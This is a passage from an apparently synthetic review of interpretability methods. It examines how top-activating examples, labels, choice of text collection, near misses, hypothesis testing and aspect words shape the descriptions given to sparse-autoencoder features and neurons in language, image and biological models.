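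But absorption may be only part of the explanation. Sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to prevent such problems in large dictionaries. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity and don't report how many of their 82 features it accounts for. Researchers could check which features are active on the failed texts. If a more specific one always is, absorption is the likely cause.

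### Labels written from the same examples

Labels generally don't avoid the problems with examples, because most published labels are based on the same strong activations. A label can be wrong wherever the examples mislead, and also where the examples are clear but the model writing the label misinterprets them.

Some features on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, have clear examples but bad labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) mentions a feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that consistently responds most strongly to the word "forever". *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature labelled as web development instructions that actually concerns the programming language Dart. Texts written from the published label did not activate it. Another feature is labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

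A reader who saw "forever" in brackets in every snippet would probably have avoided the first mistake. But both papers selected these cases to show that their own labelling methods do better, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

Examples can also suggest the wrong idea where a careful label would help. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) concludes that one feature responds to particular words, such as "sharing", "eggs" and "tax", whether or not the text involves reasoning. Because these words are common in worked problems, the texts that activate the feature most strongly look like someone working through a problem step by step. One begins "First, I need to think about the initial stage", and another works out how many toys Alex is sharing with his siblings.

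Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured label failures more systematically. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. Karne kept those whose labels described a topic or meaning, such as "Olympic athletes", and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The results for an early and a late layer were:

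| Version of the sentence | Inactive at layer 16 | Inactive at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| An unrelated English sentence | 78.3% | 94.5% |

A feature for Olympic athletes should be active on every version of a sentence about them. In the late layer, the features failed to activate on Serbian versions about four times as often as on reworded English ones. Karne had selected features that were active on English and Russian, which somewhat exaggerates this difference. The selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, though, because it used neither of them. Karne suggests that the features are least reliable on the kinds of text that the model saw least in training.

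Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but the sentence contained the concept named by the label in only 58%. In the rest, the feature was active on English and Russian sentences that had nothing to do with its label. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. These features are active on a broader or messier set of inputs than their labels suggest, an error that neither the intruder test nor the sensitivity test can detect. Only one person made these judgments, knowing which layer and alphabet each case came from.

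Replacing the labels with the examples would probably not have prevented most of these mistakes. The labels usually fitted the strongest examples, so a person looking at those examples would presumably have formed much the same idea. But she might notice that they were all in English and be less sure about Serbian, whereas the label "Olympic athletes" doesn't indicate a language. The examples she saw would depend on which texts the program searched.

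### One label for a hundred features

A label may be accurate and still fit many features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed labels that experts had written for 722 features of two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features.

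McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. On average, the label supplies 6.65 of these and leaves 2.85, so someone who knows only the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features (2²·⁸⁵ ≈ 7.2).

The experts often left things they knew out of the label. In their notes on the plural-noun features, they described some as active in "algebra contexts" and others as active in "scientific contexts" or in several languages. An exemplar set would preserve these differences, at least where they affect which texts activate a feature most strongly. For example, one feature might have snippets from algebra textbooks, while another with the same label has snippets from biology papers.

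These figures come from one unusual collection. Its most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, so its features are probably more alike than a random selection would be. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more but hasn't measured this. A feature's number already identifies the component, so a shared label is only a problem for prediction if the features have different extensions, because then the label can't describe all of them exactly. McCann didn't compare the features' activations, so some of the 101 may be near-duplicates in different layers.

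McCann proposes a test that would settle this. A judge reads one feature's label and two texts, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a similar feature, then picks the text that matches the label. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann hasn't run the test, but it could also be done with a set of examples in place of the label, which would allow a direct comparison of labels and examples.

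### Adding a description to the examples

Paulo and Belrose scored their 56 features with the intruder test and with two label-based tests, detection and fuzzing. Human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.50 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores, compared with 0.84 with the scores of a language model that took the intruder test. How well people recognised a feature from examples was therefore only a rough guide to how well its label scored. Bad labels may be responsible, but the tests also involve different tasks, and we can't tell from these correlations how much each matters.

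Tian and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in preliminary experiments, when they gave the writing model an automatically generated description of the feature along with the examples. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues read some of them and think the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. For example, a model that is given the description "fruit" with 15 snippets about watermelon may write about pears.

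They don't give figures for this, and they compared examples alone with examples plus a description, so the result doesn't show how well a description works alone. Their measure also favours caution. If the feature were for fruit but its snippets showed only watermelon, the writer would have learned something true from the description, but the score would have been 100% with or without it.

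## One feature, different text collections, different examples

The watermelon snippets Tian and colleagues gave their writing model came from a search of 2 million tokens. A search of other text might have found different snippets, and the model might then have interpreted the feature differently. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this effect can be very large, though they studied neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, rather than SAE features.

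### Neuron 221

Researchers searched 164,246 questions from the website Quora for the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. These questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the strongest examples began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a new record contract for Queen. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from online novels, the strongest examples described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Each set has an obvious pattern, but someone who saw only one set would be unlikely to guess the patterns in the other two.

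To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and they used the marker's final state, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. A neuron's activation is one of these numbers. For comparison, they used random directions, which combine all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and sets of ten sentences chosen at random.

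Two people examined each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or just a shared length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how they had been chosen.

| How the program chose the ten sentences | Number examined | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
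| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| By chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, after the researchers had grouped together patterns that meant the same thing.

The people judging the sets may have imagined some of these patterns. One person noted 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another noted 40 in 25. But imagined patterns can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because the same people judged all three kinds of set without knowing which was which.

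### Why almost any direction gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the different examples geometrically. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences form clusters. Each collection also has its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its numbers.

In an invented example, each sentence has two numbers instead of 768. The neuron's activation is the first number, and the random direction's activation is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

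| Collection | Cluster of sentences | Position | Neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meanings of songs | (4, 7) | **4** | 8.0 |
| Questions | Programming | (1, 10) | 1 | **8.6** |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (4, 3) | **4** | 4.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Villages | (1, 6) | 1 | **5.4** |
| Novels | Taking out an object | (3, 0) | **3** | 1.8 |
| Novels | Flirting | (1, 2) | 1 | **2.2** |

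The bold numbers mark the cluster that is furthest along each direction in each collection. The neuron's ten strongest sentences will be about songs in the first collection, dated events in the second and objects in the third. These clusters differ widely only in the second number, which doesn't affect the neuron. The random direction produces three equally coherent sets, about programming, villages and flirting. Some cluster always lies furthest along a direction, and its members resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything.

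Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this account by comparing a neuron's strongest sentences with their nearest neighbours in the full space of 768 numbers. The two groups were more alike for neurons with a visible pattern than for neurons without one, which suggests that people were mostly noticing clusters. A few odd sentences also came up repeatedly, including a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the strongest examples for 56 neurons. The effect still remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

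Differences in activation strength may explain part of the result. The ranges of the ten highest activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so the two patterns could belong to different levels of activation.

BERT's directions still carry some meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often common tokens occurred in each group. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, the count showed a steady trend in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Some neurons therefore track something that holds across collections, but it appears as a gradual change in token counts over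 the whole range of activations, which the ten sentences with the highest activations would hardly reveal.

### What a coherent set is evidence for

Suppose a researcher sees a clear pattern in a neuron's ten strongest sentences and wants to know whether this supports the idea that the neuron stands for a concept. She can compare how often patterns appear for neurons and for random directions, which nobody chose to represent anything:

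0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98

A ratio of 1 would mean that the pattern gives her no reason to favour either possibility. The figure is rough because there were so few neurons and directions, but coherence clearly did very little to distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary mixture of neurons. She already knew that the program had sorted the sentences by some direction rather than drawing them by chance, and coherence is much better evidence of that (0.80 / 0.14 ≈ 5.7).

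The intruder test probably wouldn't expose the problem if all its texts came from one collection. Judges would easily spot one question about programming among four about songs, so neuron 221 would get a high score. They would also do well with the dated events or the briefcases.

Two later papers reach a similar conclusion about labels for SAE features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the labels for these features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when some parts of an SAE were frozen instead of trained, the labels for its features scored nearly as well as those for a fully trained SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote each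 label from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

These results raise a different doubt from the one raised by neuron 221. A label for a feature of an untrained network may describe its activations correctly, since random weights can respond consistently to a particular word, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a concept. With neuron 221, a label based on one collection doesn't correctly describe the activations on different text.

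### A neuron for horses or pool tables

Image models show the same dependence. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a scene-classifying network with NetDissect, a method that labels a neuron by comparing where it is active in images with the objects people have marked in them. They labelled 123 neurons twice, once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal.

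Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Other pairs of labels were close, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the neurons might respond to both things, and found that the score for the other collection's label was usually too low to count.

Some of the disagreement may come from the lists of labels, since NetDissect can't label a feature with an object that nobody has marked in the images. The collections also differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

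Ramaswamy and colleagues also started from concepts and looked for the matching directions in the network. Directions found with either image collection detected the concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. They recommend using images like those the network was trained on. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) present *DUNE*, a method for splitting up polysemantic neurons in image models, and likewise accept that the choice of images determines which concepts it can find.

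### Do SAE features depend on the collection too?

There are reasons to expect SAE features to do better. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features from one of Anthropic's models were more interpretable on average than its neurons, and more specific in what they responded to. A BERT neuron also has some value on every sentence, so every collection has ten strongest sentences, even if they have little to do with the neuron. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so searching a collection that contains nothing relevant may return nothing, which is less misleading than ten irrelevant sentences.

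Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether features that seem to represent a concept in one collection still do so in others. They looked for features of Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Using 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD collection, they found features that classified further SQuAD questions correctly about 80% of the time. Several of these features also worked on equations, where a question is unanswerable if it contains an undefined variable. Few worked well on questions about celebrities, and the features did badly on yes-or-no questions from another collection, BoolQ.

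Some features in an earlier layer worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but they weren't the ones found using SQuAD. A reader who saw only SQuAD examples would probably label the SQuAD features "unanswerable questions" and then be wrong about much of BoolQ. Part of the problem may be that BoolQ's unanswerable questions were made by pairing questions with the wrong passages, which is only one way a question can be unanswerable.

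The language of a text collection can have the same effect as its subject matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and inactive on French. Its strongest examples would look the same whether or not the collection included French texts, because they don't show where the feature was inactive.

Other evidence suggests that many features carry over. In the experiment with Serbian and Russian sentences, Karne also measured the overlap in active features. For an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, 39% of the features active on either were active on both, averaged over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Meaning therefore accounts for a good part of which features are active, but even when the meaning was the same, most of the features were active on only one version.

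Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) are more optimistic in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained SAEs on a collection of medical questions and documents, described the features from the texts that activated them most, and used the same descriptions to predict activations in five other collections. They report that the descriptions still applied. Three of the five collections took their questions from online forums and many of their documents from Wikipedia, so the style of writing changed, but all six collections were medical. A feature for kidney stones has fewer chances to activate on something else in medical text than in a novel.

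These three experiments show that a feature's apparent meaning can depend on the text collection. It remains unclear how often that meaning changes as completely as it did for neuron 221. None of the experiments repeats the BERT study with SAE features, which would mean finding the ten texts that activate each feature in a sample most strongly, doing so in several very different collections, and counting the patterns.

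### Larger and more varied collections

An obvious reply is that Bolukbasi and colleagues searched collections that were too small and too uniform, and that a large enough mixture would show everything a feature responds to. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how much size helps. One way to score a label is by how often a text that fits it activates the neuron more strongly than a text that doesn't. With n random texts, of which a share ρ fit the label, the measured score is within

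√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the true one, except with probability δ. With 10,000 texts and δ = 5%, the margin is about 0.03 if half the texts fit the label. If one in a thousand fits, it is 0.43, which is useless for a score that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing that to 0.03 would take about 2 million texts.

Larger collections help, especially with rare concepts, but the formula assumes that the texts are a random sample of those the reader cares about. More Quora questions would give a more precise score for "meanings of songs" among Quora questions but no information about novels. Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is by drawing many new samples from the same collection and relabelling the neuron each time. This detects labels that depend on a few examples that happened to be drawn, but even a perfectly stable label can fail on a different collection.

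Combining several collections solves that problem only if the display shows more than the top of a single ranking. In the invented example, a search of all three collections together would list all the songs and dated events with activations of 4 before the sentences about taking out objects, which have activations of 3. A larger collection can even make the display narrower, because the five strongest texts out of a billion are more extreme than the five strongest out of a million.

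Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. An exemplar set could likewise show a few examples from each collection separately, with their activations. A reader would then see three unrelated patterns for neuron 221 and know that none of them fully described it. Whoever builds the set would still have to decide which collections to include. Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to match the training data is sensible for a scene classifier, but harder to follow for a language model trained on a huge mixture of text. Someone who wants to predict how a feature behaves in customer conversations would do better to search such conversations for examples.

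### Texts that no collection contains

A feature's extension includes texts that nobody has written yet. No search of existing text can find them, so a researcher has to make up inputs and run the network on them.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran almost every token in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary, 255,994 of them, through the network one at a time to see which features each activated. Neuronpedia's examples for these features come from about 4.7 million tokens of text. One feature had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, mostly of the English word "the". None contained any of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in the new test, which included "InThe" and the Italian words "nel" and "nella", meaning "in the". Some of these tokens may occur in the text that Neuronpedia searched, but a reader of its examples would not have learned that they activate the feature.

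The new evidence can also mislead. The final description of this feature from Liu and colleagues' system was "Italian prepositional articles". It scored perfectly on sentences written to test it, even though it leaves out the English word that dominated the stored examples. Across 100 features, descriptions that started from single tokens were also slightly less accurate than those that started from Neuronpedia's examples (88.5% against 91.4%).

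Testing tokens one at a time also misses any activation that depends on context. Another feature was inactive on all 255,994 tokens, but when Liu and colleagues put the word "Despite" before each one, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". Their system had to select "Despite" as a word to test, because testing every pair of tokens would take about 66 billion runs, and every sequence of three about 17 quadrillion.

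## Methods that add contrast, tests or words to the examples

The usual display of a feature contains only the texts that activate it most. Researchers have tried adding near misses, texts that activate it less strongly, the results of experiments, and words that name the relevant aspect. Each addition helps with a different ambiguity, and some do more than show examples.

### Near misses and criticisms

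Near misses, which resemble the examples but don't activate the feature, correct a reader who interprets the examples too broadly. A reader who interprets them too narrowly needs to see an unusual input that does activate the feature. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed something similar in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). They present a group through a few typical members, called prototypes, and "criticisms", which are members that the prototypes represent badly.

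Suppose the watermelon feature responds to the fruit under any name. The Spanish text "una rodaja de sandía" would be a good criticism, since it activates the feature but looks nothing like the five English snippets. To make a near miss, a researcher could change one word in a snippet to get "a cold pear in the cool box and the beach an hour away". This text doesn't activate the feature, which rules out fruit in general, food and summer scenes. "A watermelon-pink lipstick" doesn't activate it either, which rules out the word "watermelon" and leaves only the right reading.

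Near misses are still a form of ostension, but the teacher also points to things that don't count. The learner may not be able to tell why. If the researcher had used "peeled a pear by the fire in January", either the pear or the season could have been the reason. A near miss that changes only one word avoids this ambiguity.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on other grass. Someone who saw its strongest images with the grass highlighted would probably label it "grass". A near miss, such as a photograph of an empty lawn marked as inactive, would reveal the mistake, but more photographs of cows in meadows might not.

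To find near misses systematically, one can start from a label. In the method of Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, a language model proposes a concept for a neuron in an image model. It then lists sister concepts, which belong to the same broader category, as Pembroke corgis and golden retrievers are both dogs. An image generator makes pictures of the concept and its sisters, and the label's score is

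s = (pairs in which the concept's picture activates the neuron more than the sister's) / (all pairs)

Suppose a neuron responds equally to all fruit and its label is "watermelon". The label would score close to 1 if pictures of watermelons were compared with pictures of cars and chairs, but only about 0.5 if they were compared with sister concepts such as pears and pineapples, because the neuron responds just as strongly to those.

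Sister concepts can fail to expose a wrong label, though, if none of them share the property that the neuron responds to. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes a neuron in GoogLeNet that helps to detect strawberries by responding to red objects. It doesn't respond to unripe strawberries or to strawberries in greyscale photographs. If the neuron were labelled "strawberry", testing it on sister concepts such as bananas and blueberries would not reveal the mistake, because neither is red. Testing it on a fire engine would reveal the mistake, but a fire engine isn't a sister concept of strawberries.

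Near misses can also show that a good score on an easier test meant little. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook gave the intruder test to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, using stretches of 33 amino acids. The amino acids marked in the intruder usually differed from those marked in the other four stretches, so Claude could find the intruder from those alone. In 150 trials, the intruder had the same most common marked amino acid as the other four. Claude was right in 15.3% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% of the other trials for the same features.

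Jedryszek and Crook also took care that the marks didn't reveal the intruder. A program copied a real pattern of marks from one of the feature's other examples onto the intruder. A rule that used only the positions of the marks then identified the intruder 20.4% of the time. With randomly placed marks, it would have done so 80.4% of the time, because the real examples always had a mark in the centre. This supports the suspicion that random brackets can make an intruder test too easy, though the size of the effect depends on how the program cuts out the examples.

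One can also make contrasts from the examples themselves instead of searching for them. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a display that shows each strongly activating image with two reconstructions, one with the feature amplified and one with it suppressed. For a watermelon feature, the viewer could see whether suppression fades the melon or the sunlight. But what a feature adds to a reconstruction may differ from what activates it, so the viewer would still need to test her conclusion on new images.

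### Examples from the whole range

Showing weaker activations as well as strong ones helps readers see how broad a feature is. The invented food feature, for example, is most active on watermelon, less on other fruit and least on other food. A display with one text from each level might show a watermelon, a pear and a bowl of soup. A reader would see that the feature responds to food in general, and most strongly to watermelon.

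The examples shown depend on how the program divides the range. If it ranks the feature's 10,000 texts and draws one from each tenth, the top tenth contains all 100 watermelon texts and all 900 about other fruit. The display will then include a watermelon text only one time in ten, and nine of its ten texts will be about other food. It fairly represents what usually activates the feature, but usually omits what activates it most. Dividing the range by activation value shows all three levels, though the reader also needs to know how many texts each level contains.

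Weak activations can reveal differences between features whose strong examples look equally clear. Jedryszek and Crook found one feature that mostly marked the amino acid glutamine and another that marked leucine. The table shows how often each feature's activations fell on its preferred amino acid:

| Threshold, as a share of the feature's maximum | Glutamine feature | Leucine feature |
|---|---|---|
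| 60% | 65% | 100% |
| 15% | 8% | 67% |

At the lower threshold, each feature was active on about half of all occurrences of its amino acid. "Leucine" therefore remains a fair description of the leucine feature, but most of what weakly activates the glutamine feature is not glutamine.

The choice of inputs also affects tests of labels. Jedryszek and Crook examined ten features that respond to an amino acid only in certain contexts, and calculated how well a label naming only the amino acid could predict their activations. On the five strongest examples combined with five random ones, the median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.47. On random examples alone it was 0.08, because these contained many occurrences of the amino acid that didn't activate the feature.

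To get a description of a feature, researchers showed Claude examples grouped into high, medium and low activation and asked what distinguished the groups. They didn't compare this with showing only the strongest examples, so it isn't clear how much the wider range helped.

This is the most conservative remedy. It is ordinary ostension, or defining by pointing, much like Quine's advice to point at several places along the river. But it still shows only inputs that activate the feature, so it can't reveal that a mathematics feature doesn't activate on algebra. It also can't show which aspect is relevant when all the examples, strong and weak, have several in common.

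### Testing rival hypotheses

An investigator with access to the network can list the interpretations of a feature that fit the examples, then write new inputs to find out which is right, so she doesn't have to rely on a good display of examples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with GPT-5. GPT-5 receives the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is correct. A program runs the text through the network, and GPT-5 uses the result to accept, reject or revise the hypothesis, or to try another text. The process ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a limit.

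The standard method had labeled one feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the system narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature had a label about locks in computer programs that run several tasks at once. A test with "He turned the lock on the door" showed that ordinary locks don't activate the feature, and the final description includes this.

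Han and colleagues compared their labels with ones that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, as on Neuronpedia. They used 120 features from three language models. In one test, a model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half the strength of its best known example. In the other, a model used the label to predict activations on held-out texts. Averaging their twelve groups of ten features gives:

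| | Single-pass labels | SAGE labels |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences that activated the feature | 30% | 59% |
| Correlation between predicted and real activations | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The labels improved most on the test that favors narrow labels. A writer who knows that the feature responds to "can't" will produce more successes than one who thinks it responds to any negative contraction. The labels improved much less on the prediction test, which used texts with high, medium and low activations. Starting with 15 hypotheses instead of 5 raised prediction accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667.

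Part of the problem may be that the system writes each text to confirm one hypothesis rather than to distinguish it from the others. To test "fruit in general", GPT-5 might write "a bowl of ripe watermelon", which would also activate the feature under most of the other hypotheses. The instructions partly guard against this by calling for at least one hypothesis about what does not activate the feature.

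A more efficient investigator would choose texts for which the readings predict different results. She could distinguish the five watermelon readings in at most three tests, starting with the pear by the winter fire. If the pear activates the feature, only "fruit in general" and "food" remain, and she can use the lentil soup to distinguish them. If it doesn't, she can use the lipstick to check whether the feature responds to the word, and the Spanish slice to distinguish the fruit from summer scenes.

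In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test descriptions of neurons in image models. They first discard neurons whose strong activations don't stand out clearly from their usual ones. For each remaining neuron, they take the image regions that activate it most strongly, group them by similarity and find phrases that match each group. They then use an image generator to make pictures from each phrase. The phrase's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do.

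One neuron had two candidate descriptions, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Both came from the images that activated it most strongly, so looking at those images again wouldn't have helped much in choosing between them. Pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, compared with 26% for pictures of beards.

Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3% for neurons in ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for the best existing method. This exaggerates the improvement, because they drop every description that scores below the average and then average the rest. If three descriptions scored 20%, 60% and 100%, dropping the worst would raise the average from 60% to 80% without improving any of them. Without this step, their method scored 72.9%, and leaving out unclear neurons raised even that figure. Removing bad descriptions is still useful, as long as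 readers know that some neurons may have none.

### Descriptions of neurons in monkeys

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to neurons in the macaque visual cortex. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. They used this network to search 1.2 million photographs for the 15 that activate each neuron most and, for many neurons, the 15 that activate it least. A language model wrote detailed captions for these photographs, then used the captions to describe what excites and what suppresses the neuron. An image generator made new pictures from the descriptions.

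A description of what excites a neuron succeeded if the best of its pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of photographs. A description of what suppresses it succeeded if the best picture produced a weaker response than 95% of photographs. The researchers could rotate, resize and move each picture to improve the result, and did the same with random images for comparison. V1 is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and V4 is a later one:

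| Description | Neurons | Success with the description | Success with random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What excites V4 neurons | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| What suppresses V4 neurons | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| What excites V1 neurons | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| What suppresses V1 neurons | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the test for success is less strict than it sounds. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are above the 95th percentile, so a picture can succeed and still activate the neuron much less than the 15 strongest photographs do. The researchers also tested the pictures on the digital twin, not on monkeys.

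They also didn't compare rival descriptions. The language model wrote one description and never revised it based on the results. They instructed it to use phrases like "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". Since a picture of an eye usually contains such a form, both descriptions could succeed. A picture of a polished black marble, which fits only the first description, would show which was better.

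The 15 weakest images show what drives a neuron below its usual level of activity, and are not near misses. Lad and colleagues therefore used them only for neurons that are fairly active to begin with. An SAE feature has no equivalent set, because its activation is exactly zero on most inputs and can't go lower. Borowski and colleagues found that minimally activating images help people understand units in image models, but any 15 of the many texts on which an SAE feature is zero would be an arbitrary choice.

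The weaker result for suppression in V1 might reflect a limit of language, since neurons there respond to details such as the exact angle and spacing of edges, which people rarely put into words. But the image generator may also be bad at drawing these details, or each neuron may have too many different suppressors for one description to cover. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

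In this kind of testing, the examples suggest hypotheses, and researchers use the feature's activations on new inputs to choose among them. This resolves the examples' ambiguity only between hypotheses that someone has thought of, and all three studies stated their hypotheses in words. If a feature's pattern has no good description, every hypothesis may fail without a better one taking its place. A reader could still study the tested inputs and their activations as examples. Unlike the texts that activate the feature most strongly, these inputs were chosen to test hypotheses.

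### Naming the aspect

A single word can sometimes prevent an example from being misunderstood. Some image classifiers explain a decision by showing a patch of a training image that resembles part of the new one. The viewer may agree that the two look alike without knowing in what way. To address this, Nauta and colleagues measured how much colour, shape, texture and similar properties contribute to the resemblance, and reported this beside the patch, in *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2021).

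People who look at the same examples attend to different aspects of them. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, some participants described the "branches" feature as tree branches. Others mentioned the texture of bark, the colour brown or the way the branches fork, and one thought the feature might relate to the habitat or size of the bird in the pictures. These ideas would lead to different predictions about whether the feature responds to antlers or a brown fence.

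*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* describes four neurons that are highly active on strawberries. One responds to red objects, two respond to dots and bumps, and one responds to natural objects with a triangular outline. If an aspect word such as "colour", "texture" or "shape" appeared beside each neuron's examples, a viewer would know which property of a strawberry to look for in other images.

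One way to find the right word is to change one aspect of an example at a time. *AnyBottle* (2026) instructs an automated investigator called MAIA to remove or change an image's colours and check whether the activation survives, replace or blur the texture but keep the outline, and crop the image to the part that seems to matter. MAIA must also state which attributes the concept does not need, and say when it has inferred this from the examples without a test. Cropping would help with the neuron for grass near animals, since the grass alone should not activate it.

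For language models, the most useful aspect words may be "word" and "meaning". Han and colleagues examined a feature whose label mentioned land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. They found in tests that it responds mainly to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it. Their new label begins by describing it as a detector of a lexeme, a unit of vocabulary, so readers know not to expect it to activate on every text about life on land.

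Writing "meaning" beside the watermelon snippets would rule out the word "watermelon" itself as the feature, as the lipstick example did, but readers still couldn't tell whether the feature covers only watermelons, all fruit or all food. The cold pear example settles that. An aspect word therefore tells readers in which respect the examples are alike, while near misses show how similar another snippet must be to count.

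An aspect word reintroduces language, so the learner must already understand the word, as Wittgenstein noted for "this colour". The word can also be wrong, but using it commits a researcher to much less than a full label would, and the researcher can often test it with one or two inputs. Aspect words help least when a feature doesn't correspond to any single aspect that people have a name for.

### Annotated examples and mixed descriptions

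Words can also describe the individual examples instead of what they share. This seems particularly useful for proteins, because a row of letters such as "AYLHSQGVIH" means little to most readers. In Jedryszek and Crook's intruder test, each example came with the protein's name and up to five notes from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. In one example, the marked letter was an H, for the amino acid histidine. According to the notes, it lay in a protein kinase, next to a site that accepts protons.

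Their results don't show that readers need such notes. The readers were all language models. On 20 features that each respond to one amino acid, Claude's accuracy was about 96% with or without the notes, but it could find those intruders from the marked letters alone. On the main set of 141 features, Claude always had the notes. Letting it write out its reasoning had a much larger effect, raising its accuracy on the 20 simple features from 17% to 97%.

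The notes may have helped more when Claude described what the examples had in common. Jedryszek and Crook checked its descriptions of the 17 features that had passed the intruder test. Every description named the right amino acids. Sixteen also included a claim about context that the researchers could check, such as "zinc coordination", and 11 of these claims passed the check. Removing the proteins whose notes Claude had seen changed none of these results.

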